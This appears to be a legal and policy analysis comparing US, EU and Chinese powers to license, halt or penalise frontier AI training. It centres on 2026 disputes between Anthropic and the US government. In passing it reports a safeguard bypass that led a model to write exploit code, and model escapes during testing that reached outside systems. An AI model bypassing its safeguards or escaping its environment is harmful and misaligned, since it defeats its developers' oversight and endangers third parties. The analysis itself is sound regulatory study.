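The agency should investigate, because its staff can understand the training logs. Lawyers who took no part in reviewing the firm's application should decide whether to bring a case. A court should decide whether the firm broke the law and what it must pay.

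Combining these roles is faster because nobody new has to learn the case, and it isn't automatically unconstitutional. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate a doctor and then hold a hearing on the same charges. But an AI agency with all three roles would decide whether a firm had disobeyed the agency's own refusal and then set the fine. An official could use that power to punish a company for appealing or for criticizing the agency.

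If a regulator must rely on someone else to sue a firm, that person can block the case. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Attorney General can sue to enforce an emergency order, so a President could protect a favored firm by telling the Justice Department not to sue. State attorneys general who opt in can sue over failures in reporting and verification, but not over emergency orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department might also decline a case because of limited resources or other priorities. It says Congress could let an agency file its own lawsuits.

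The FTC must generally offer a civil-penalty case to the Justice Department first, but may sue on its own if the department hasn't acted within 45 days. This compromise is reasonable for fines, but a 60-day training run would be three-quarters finished by then. For an injunction, the AI agency should be able to sue on its own after two days.

### Moving the run abroad

A firm could try to avoid the license by training in another country. Courts presume that American statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the law should expressly cover foreign runs by American companies and the businesses they control. The FRONTIER Act does part of this. Its emergency orders bind a developer's affiliates, and it covers models that are "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". But a model still in training at a foreign subsidiary has arguably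 not yet been made available or used.

Building a new site abroad is slow and expensive. Epoch AI puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. Renting existing chips is easier. Avellar and Grunewald report that, as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate that access. The department can already attach conditions to export licenses for chips. One condition could require a foreign data center to refuse any run above the threshold that had not passed an American review or an equivalent one.

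Enforcing that condition requires knowing where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick response should mean the chip is nearby. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and a sophisticated smuggler can manipulate the timing. Avellar and Grunewald also doubt that the export-control bureau will have enough money for close supervision, even if Congress grants the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027. They would rely heavily on exporters and accredited private auditors.

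The government can also control access to American customers. A law could forbid the sale in the United States of any model whose training had not passed the required review, wherever the training took place. For a company that earns most of its revenue from Americans, losing those sales could cost more than any fine in the FRONTIER Act. But a sales ban, like a release license, doesn't address theft of the model during training or the company's internal use of it, and it has little effect on a firm with no American customers. Where a sales ban fails, the United States would have to rely mainly on the supply of chips, which gives it leverage only while firms can't get enough good chips elsewhere.

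## What happened when the US government restricted models without a dedicated law

In 2026 the US government twice used older laws to restrict an AI developer's models, both times Anthropic's. In February the Pentagon set out to exclude the company from military work, and Anthropic sued. In June the company withdrew its two newest models in response to a Commerce Department order and entered negotiations.

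### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It made Fable generally available with strong safeguards, but gave Mythos, which has fewer, only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. The Treasury doesn't run export controls, but Bessent already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

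At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from accessing either model. The ban included foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. Axios's sources said officials gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

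The government said little in public about its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the bypass, and it replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so denying foreigners access to Fable would not have denied them this ability. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large stake in the results. Officials may also have feared that the same method would unlock something worse, but outsiders can't judge whether that fear was reasonable without published reasons.

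The order also came after the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. That testing was voluntary and produced no binding decision, so it did not protect the company when another part of the government became alarmed.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos again. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

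Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the President had declined in an executive order to authorize mandatory licensing of model releases.

Anthropic announced four undertakings when the controls ended:

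- Government partners would get earlier access to major new models and their safeguards.
- The company would quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and misuse.
- It would assign staff and computing power to joint research.
- It would work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic described these measures as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It isn't clear which of them officials had asked for, or whether Commerce would have lifted the controls without them. The classifier dealt with the reported bypass, but the promise of computing power for government research had little to do with it.

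### An export license for using a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses to export sensitive goods, software and technology. Under the department's regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. This helps explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own staff.

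Commerce usually imposes controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter saying that certain transactions now need a license. Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog, identifies the June directive as one of these letters. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting that the order required US approval before foreign nationals could use the models. In the terms used earlier, Commerce moved two models from free action to prior approval.

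The directive was new in what Commerce counted as an export. Bloomberg Law reports that Lutnick had stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. When a customer asks Fable to repair some code, the customer receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, Commerce had advised cloud providers that supplying computing capacity to foreign customers wasn't in itself an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls of its kind. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, also discussed it as unprecedented. Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, was writing three days after the letter, which the government had not made public.

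A firm could therefore have argued that the statute didn't reach this far, much as importers had argued successfully about the word "regulate" in the tariff case. Getting a judge to consider the argument would have been harder, because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A firm has to claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted plainly outside their powers, not just that the decision was arbitrary or badly explained. Courts seldom accept the claim that officials acted plainly outside their powers. Ignoring the letter and arguing later would have been reckless, because a willful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

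Anthropic said it disagreed with the directive but would comply. Neither its statements nor the news reports of the episode mention a lawsuit by anyone, so no court appears to have examined the directive before Commerce lifted it.

Congress passed no law changing Commerce's powers during those 18 days. Senator Warner and four colleagues did not send their letter of complaint until August, weeks after Fable had returned. In practice, only Commerce's own willingness to negotiate limited what it did.

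### The Pentagon's designation

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the earlier dispute began over a contract. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two because it didn't think Claude was safe for either purpose.

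On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The supporting analysis came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael dated March 2. Hegseth formally designated the company on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on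 a contract.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. On March 9, Anthropic sued in a federal district court in California over the first and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the second.

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 but delayed it for a week so that the government could seek a stay from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. The government appealed on April 2 without asking for an emergency stay.

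Lin's final decision, issued on August 27, rested largely on how the Pentagon had reached its own. The statute in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In his memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government eventually stopped pressing that argument. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust the company, which Michael had based partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

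Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no notice or chance to respond, and had exceeded its authority under the statute. The statute didn't let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. It also required a finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the record didn't show that the Pentagon had considered any.

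The statute also required Hegseth to notify the relevant congressional committees. He did, but the letters didn't describe any alternatives he had considered. A notice like that informs a legislature without helping it judge the decision. Some legislators have since sought a stronger remedy, and by late July a defense bill in Congress contained language that would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company merely for declining contract terms.

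Lin found that Anthropic had failed to show that the President exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, still thought the ruling went too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees that national security can't end judicial review but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but a much weaker reason to stop a military contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

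### The second court disagrees

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a conflict. The balancing of hardships described earlier favored the government here, even though the company claimed it could lose billions of dollars.

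On September 25, the same three judges upheld that designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in continuing to use Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The two decisions concerned different statutes, and Lin was also reviewing the much broader orders of February 27, but their constitutional conclusions are hard to reconcile. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit found no violation of Anthropic's rights to free speech or due process. Lin had found violations of both rights on largely the same facts.

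Together, the rulings gave Anthropic a partial victory. Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer had said after the March injunction that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, and this proved largely right for military work.

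CCIA, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, objected to the ruling. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the matter was still open in mid-November. The Ninth Circuit had put the appeal from the March injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and that appeal was still open in October. The government was expected to appeal Lin's August decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

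The second statute helped the Pentagon considerably, because an agency with two overlapping powers can lose in court over one and keep much of its restriction under the other. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would remove some of that overlap, apart from the loophole described earlier.

### Why one dispute reached judgment

The courts were slower than the negotiations, except at the first stage in California:

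| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| California suit to preliminary injunction | March 9 to March 26 | 17 |
| Export controls, from letter to removal | June 12 to June 30 | 18 |
| D.C. Circuit petition to refusal of a stay | March 9 to April 8 | 30 |
| California suit to final decision | March 9 to August 27 | 171 |
| D.C. Circuit petition to decision | March 9 to September 25 | 200 |

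If Anthropic had sued on the evening of June 12 and the case had moved as fast as the one in March, a judge would have ruled on June 29, one day before Commerce lifted the controls. With another week's delay for an appeal, Fable would have come back on July 6 at the earliest, five days later than it did. This assumes Anthropic would have won under a statute that bars most of the arguments it used in March. On this timeline, negotiating was the better choice even for a company sure it was right.

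A compromise also required less of Anthropic in June than in March. In March, the company would have had to give up two limits that it had publicly called essential, and Hegseth had announced that his decision was final. In June, it had to accept a stricter classifier and closer cooperation, which it had already said it wanted.

The evidence was also better in March than in June. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's politics in the same posts that announced the bans, and the procurement statute required written findings that a judge could check. The June letter gave almost no reasons. An official who gives bad reasons is easier to sue than one who gives none, at least when the law doesn't require any. A statute should therefore make written reasons, even just a page, a condition of any order, including one issued in 90 minutes.

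Both episodes also suggest that a short hearing can be useful. Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake. In June, a day of joint testing might have shown whether weaker models could reproduce Amazon's result. If officials thought even a day's delay was too dangerous, they could have held the hearing just after the shutdown and still finished two weeks sooner.

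### Depending on the government's goodwill

A firm that depends on the government for contracts, licenses and security clearances has an obvious reason not to sue it. Anthropic sued in March anyway. It estimated that the Pentagon's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it may have had little goodwill left to protect after measures that costly.

By June Anthropic had more to lose. A week before the export letter, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had just refused to reconsider the designation. Anthropic was already fighting in two courts, and it needed officials' cooperation to extend Mythos to more organizations. A third lawsuit could have put that cooperation at risk. No document shows that this kept Anthropic from suing, but the company's tone afterwards is consistent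 with it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a "fragile truce". Even after Anthropic won before Lin in August, its spokesperson spoke mainly of working productively with the government.

Smaller developers would find it harder to sue. Before the March injunction, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had already moved a government contract to a competitor's model. A large company can survive a few weeks of this disruption, but a start-up with six months of cash may have to settle a case it would probably win. So the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often the government oversteps its powers.

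In April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia negotiated, the administration reversed its position that summer, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a license application, but neither side had much reason to ask a court whether the payment broke that rule.

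The main weakness of bargaining as a check on the government is that the two parties can reach terms that suit them both, while nobody represents competitors, customers or people whom the model might harm. The June bargain might have been too hard or too easy on Anthropic. It didn't bind any other developer, and the public learned its terms mostly from the company's website.

The best argument for acting without a dedicated law is speed. Officials had the models offline within hours, the reported bypass was fixed in about two weeks, and government testers gained better access. If the Amazon report had revealed something catastrophic, the quick shutdown would look like a success. A licensing law could allow equally fast action while requiring the agency to publish any undertakings, tie them to the risk that prompted the order, and offer the same terms to every developer in the same position.

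### How far this carries over to training

Neither episode involved permission to train a model. A supply-chain designation controls what the government and its contractors buy, so Anthropic could still train any model it wanted. The designation could reduce the revenue a developer uses to pay for training, but only slowly.

The export order comes closer because it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce could try the same approach with an unfinished model by forbidding the developer to let any foreign national work on it. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens, so a developer might have to pause the run while it replaced part of the team. But a firm with enough American engineers could continue, and the order would do nothing to stop a model from escaping. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a danger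 inside the data center.

The facts would also be harder to establish during a training run. Fable was on sale, so Amazon could find the bypass and Anthropic could compare the results with other companies' models. Usually only the developer can examine a model that is still in training, so officials would have less evidence when they issued the order, and outsiders would be less able to tell whether it was justified.

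The evidence is thin in other ways. Both disputes involved the same wealthy company and the same administration, and the first may have influenced the second, so the effect of the laws is hard to separate from the effect of the quarrel. Most of what is known about June comes from Anthropic. But in their August letter, the senators also complained about the handling of OpenAI's new models, which suggests that the problem is wider than one feud.

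## How the European Union divides these powers and China concentrates them

Neither the European Union nor China requires a firm to get approval before training a model. In the EU, firms developing the largest models already have legal duties during training. In China, officials check a finished model before the public can use it.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 after the elected European Parliament and the Council of ministers from the member states approved it. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office.

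### A large training run under the AI Act

Suppose the firm in the earlier 60-day example, whose run uses just over 10^26 operations, plans to sell its model in Europe. The Act would apply even if the data center were in Texas, because it covers firms that put models on the EU market, wherever they trained them.

| Point in the run | What the Act requires or allows | Can it stop the training? |
|---|---|---|
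| Firm books the chips | Notice within two weeks (Article 52) | No |
| Day 6, at 10^25 operations | Continuing duties on testing, risk, incidents and security (Article 55) | No |
| Any later day | Information requests and evaluations (Articles 91 and 92) | No |
| After a worrying evaluation | Request to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Arguably, as a way to reduce the risk |
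| After a violation | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Only by deterrence |

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and so presents "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. A firm that books 50,000 chips knows well before training starts that it will pass the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission expects notice at the planning stage for this reason. If the firm could wait until it passed the threshold, the notice wouldn't be due until day 20, when a third of the run would be complete.

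The firm may argue in its notice that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument, but it can't block the training run, and the firm doesn't have to wait for an answer. American merger review is stricter because giving notice starts a waiting period.

The European threshold is ten times lower than the FRONTIER Act's. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, that difference equals about 15 months of progress. The European Commission must also adjust the threshold when technology changes, according to its *General FAQ*, and it can designate a model below the threshold that is as capable as the most advanced ones. The FRONTIER Act allows neither a lower threshold nor designation by capability, so the European rule is much better suited to dangerous models trained with relatively little compute.

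Article 55 then requires the firm to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* shows that these risks include those from a model's development as well as its sale and use. A firm with poor security could therefore be breaking the law on day six, even though no official had to inspect its data center on day one.

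Most developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must send the AI Office a safety and security report before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta declined to sign. Firms that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

The duties can also pass to another company. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. A company that trained the example model for another 20 days on the same chips would use exactly a third, so it would become a provider only if it trained for longer.

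### What the Commission can demand

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*.

In July, the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logs of the testers' activity, so that the developer can't learn which abilities worry them. The FRONTIER Act gives federal staff no comparable powers.

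The Commission also chooses its outside experts. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other in the past 12 months. A developer can object to an expert who isn't independent, but it can't pick a more lenient one. A very large developer could do that under the FRONTIER Act.

If an evaluation finds a serious problem, *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The article doesn't mention stopping a training run. The Commission could argue that pausing a run reduces a risk arising from development, but the developer would reply that lawmakers included the power to withdraw a model but not the power to halt training.

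The July rules also let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if the model threatens serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The rules set no expiry date for these orders. CCIA Europe (2026), the European branch of the technology trade association, objected to the draft in April, arguing that the Act allows such orders only against AI systems, not the underlying models, and that the draft gave developers no right to be heard.

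The second objection has a partial answer. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, officials normally hear the company before acting, but in an emergency they can hear it soon afterwards. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because the Commission can't use procedural rules to give itself a power that the Act withholds.

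The maximum fine can be small relative to a fast-growing company's current sales because, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. A developer that took in $5 billion last year would face a maximum of $150 million. If it now took in $184 million a day, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, that would be less than a day's sales. In EU competition cases, the relevant year is the one before the decision, so a slow investigation would raise the maximum for a growing company.

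### Who can check the Commission

The Parliament and the Council have more control over the rules than over individual cases. If the Commission changes the computation threshold, either can block the change within three months. EU law expressly allows this kind of veto, which *INS v. Chadha* rules out in the United States. Representatives of the member states also had to review the July rules before the Commission could adopt them.

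Neither body votes on whether to investigate or fine a developer. Members of the Parliament can question the Commission and cut its budget, and a two-thirds vote can force all the commissioners to resign, but that is far too drastic for a dispute over one model. Questions can still produce useful facts. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports how Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, answered a question about whether the office had enough technical capacity. The 40 staff work on AI safety and oversee every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

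The AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model, but the board can't veto the evaluation. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and so can a panel of independent scientists, which may send a formal alert about a dangerous model under Article 90. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, but none of these groups can make the Commission open a case.

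The EU courts provide the strongest check. A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can replace a fine with a higher or lower one. On technical questions, they usually look for obvious errors, much as American judges do. Suing doesn't suspend the decision. To get a suspension, the developer has to show serious and irreparable harm, and lost money rarely qualifies.

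Member states, the Council and the Parliament can also challenge a Commission decision without showing that it harmed them. American states have no such right, and two of them lost *United States v. Texas* for that reason. The European rule partly fixes the imbalance in who can sue, because a government that thinks the Commission was too lenient with a developer can at least sue. It would probably still lose if the Commission had declined to open a case, since the Act provides only that the Commission "may" investigate.

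### The Commission as investigator and judge

The Commission investigates a developer, decides whether it broke the Act and sets the fine. European courts have long accepted this arrangement in competition law, provided judges can fully review the result. Before deciding, the Commission shows the company its preliminary findings. Under the July rules, the company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the unredacted file, except for internal documents, but its own engineers can't.

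These safeguards protect a company from a careless decision better than from a biased one, because the officials who wrote the accusations help to draft the final decision. The case stays with the officials who know it, but judges may take years to correct their mistakes. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for breaking competition law. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014 but annulled it in 2022, after the Court of Justice had sent the case back. The Commission lost its final appeal in 2024.

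The arrangement can also make enforcement too weak. The commissioners decide together, and some have other priorities, including trade with the United States. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission postponed a €2.95 billion fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected, then imposed it a few days later. The delay did no harm in a case about online advertising, but a similar objection could matter a great deal if a dangerous model were about to go on sale.

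### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission soon had two incidents from that summer to examine: the OpenAI escape that reached Hugging Face, and a test in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the office had sent both companies formal requests for information. Virkkunen had described the requests five days earlier without naming the companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether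 the developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. The scientific panel held a special meeting the same day to discuss loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

By December 6, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. Two 60-day training runs could have been completed in that time. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

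### Does the Act cover research?

Both escapes happened during testing, and the companies' best defense is that the Act does not cover testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Read literally, these provisions would excuse a developer from liability under the Act if its unreleased model broke into another company.

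The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that those words would mean little if risks before release did not count. Its guidelines start a model's life at the large pretraining run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests officials may argue that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

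That argument is fairly strong if the model was already on sale in some form or the developer later released it, because the developer then had duties toward that model and testing was part of developing it. The argument is much weaker for a model the developer never sells or releases. The exclusion doesn't protect "testing in real world conditions", but the escape doesn't count as such testing, even though the agents reached real companies, because the Act defines it as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

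The Commission's FAQ counts internal use of a model as putting it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. This might cover a model that writes the code behind a chatbot sold in Europe. It is less clear whether it covers a model used only to help design its successor, although that use may be more dangerous.

The dates may give OpenAI a further defense. It disclosed the breach in July, before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on August 2. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the company could argue that a penalty can't apply to earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if the same weaknesses continued after August 2, or if OpenAI gave a misleading reply to the Commission's requests.

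The guidelines don't bind judges, so only the Court of Justice can settle what the exclusion covers. If the companies' reading is correct, the Commission can learn of a training run before it begins but can do very little about it until the firm uses or sells the model. Drafters elsewhere can avoid this dispute by stating that a general exemption for research doesn't cover training runs above the threshold or tests of the resulting models.

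### China's check before public launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other government bodies. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A firm can therefore train a model with 10^26 operations and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

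A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment before launch, and its provider must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The provider tests the model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests and ask for changes before passing the file to the national office. Chinese law calls this a filing rather than a license, but the provider can't properly launch the service until the CAC accepts it. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

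Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the press in March 2023 and let invited users try it. It opened the service to everyone at the end of August, after the regulator had cleared it. The model was complete and in limited use during that time, so the rules delayed its public release but not its training.

The assessment mostly covers a model's outputs. A technical standard published in 2024 required firms to test a model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Its list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and includes discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. Firms also have to check samples of their training data, so the rules influence training indirectly. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable if the answers are rude or politically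 awkward, but not if they would help someone release a pathogen.

The filing rules also arguably do not cover a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights on a foreign website without running a public service in China, a gap that matters for catastrophic risk.

### What a Chinese firm can do about a refusal

On paper, a firm can ask for administrative reconsideration, in which officials review the decision, or sue under the Administrative Litigation Law. That law lets companies challenge an agency's refusal to grant a license or its failure to act. Judges can overturn a decision that is unlawful or clearly inappropriate.

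These remedies would be hard to use against the CAC. A firm may never receive a refusal, only further requests for changes, and officials could argue that a filing isn't a license at all. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and the courts work under Party leadership. There is no well-known case of an AI developer suing over a rejected filing.

The case of the ride-hailing company DiDi is typical of how such disputes end. In July 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app, two days after announcing a security review of the company. A year later, the CAC fined DiDi about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion. DiDi publicly accepted the penalty and did not sue. The app returned to app stores in January 2023.

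The CAC helped write the AI rules, accepts or rejects filings, investigates violations and can order a service to stop. Those rules rest on broader cybersecurity and data laws passed by the national legislature, which has no role in individual cases. The DiDi episode also suggests that the formal limits of the 2023 measures matter less than they would in Europe. If Chinese leaders wanted a training run stopped, a firm would probably stop it without asking for a legal basis.

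### Comparing them with the American proposals

| System | Speed | Main source of expertise | Main protection against misuse of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fast interim orders, but slow investigations and appeals | AI Office staff and experts it appoints | Written procedure, review by independent courts |
| Chinese rules | Months for a filing, days for an order | Firms' own tests and internet regulators | Internal review; lawsuits on paper |
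| FRONTIER Act | Secretary can halt training at once | Private verifiers that developers hire | Time limits, then a federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce must first persuade a judge | Evaluators that developers choose | Judge decides without deference |

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four that clearly lets officials halt a training run. The Commission could act as quickly, but its interim power mainly concerns the market and requires signs of a violation. If a model tried to escape on day 30 from a firm that had followed every rule, the Commission might have no violation to base an order on. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is danger instead, which is the right test in an emergency.

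The EU has the best arrangements for finding out what a model can do. Its officials can examine the weights, and the experts who help them don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But forty safety staff is a small number for that work. The CAC has decided hundreds of filings, so it has more practice than the Commission or any American agency at examining models before launch. Most of that practice is in checking content, such as whether a chatbot will discuss a banned subject, and is little help in judging whether a model can break out of a data center.

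Protection against misuse of these powers depends mostly on whether someone independent can overrule the regulator. A developer in the EU can expect judges to review the file and cancel the fine if necessary. A developer covered by the FRONTIER Act can expect the same from a federal court, though perhaps only after 45 days. A Chinese developer has much less reason to expect independent review, and neither Chinese remedy helps the public if the CAC approves a dangerous model for political or commercial reasons.

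Congress could copy the EU's access powers and its way of appointing experts without much constitutional difficulty. Copying the Commission's power to impose binding fines would be harder, because a court might decide that a fined company was entitled to a jury trial.
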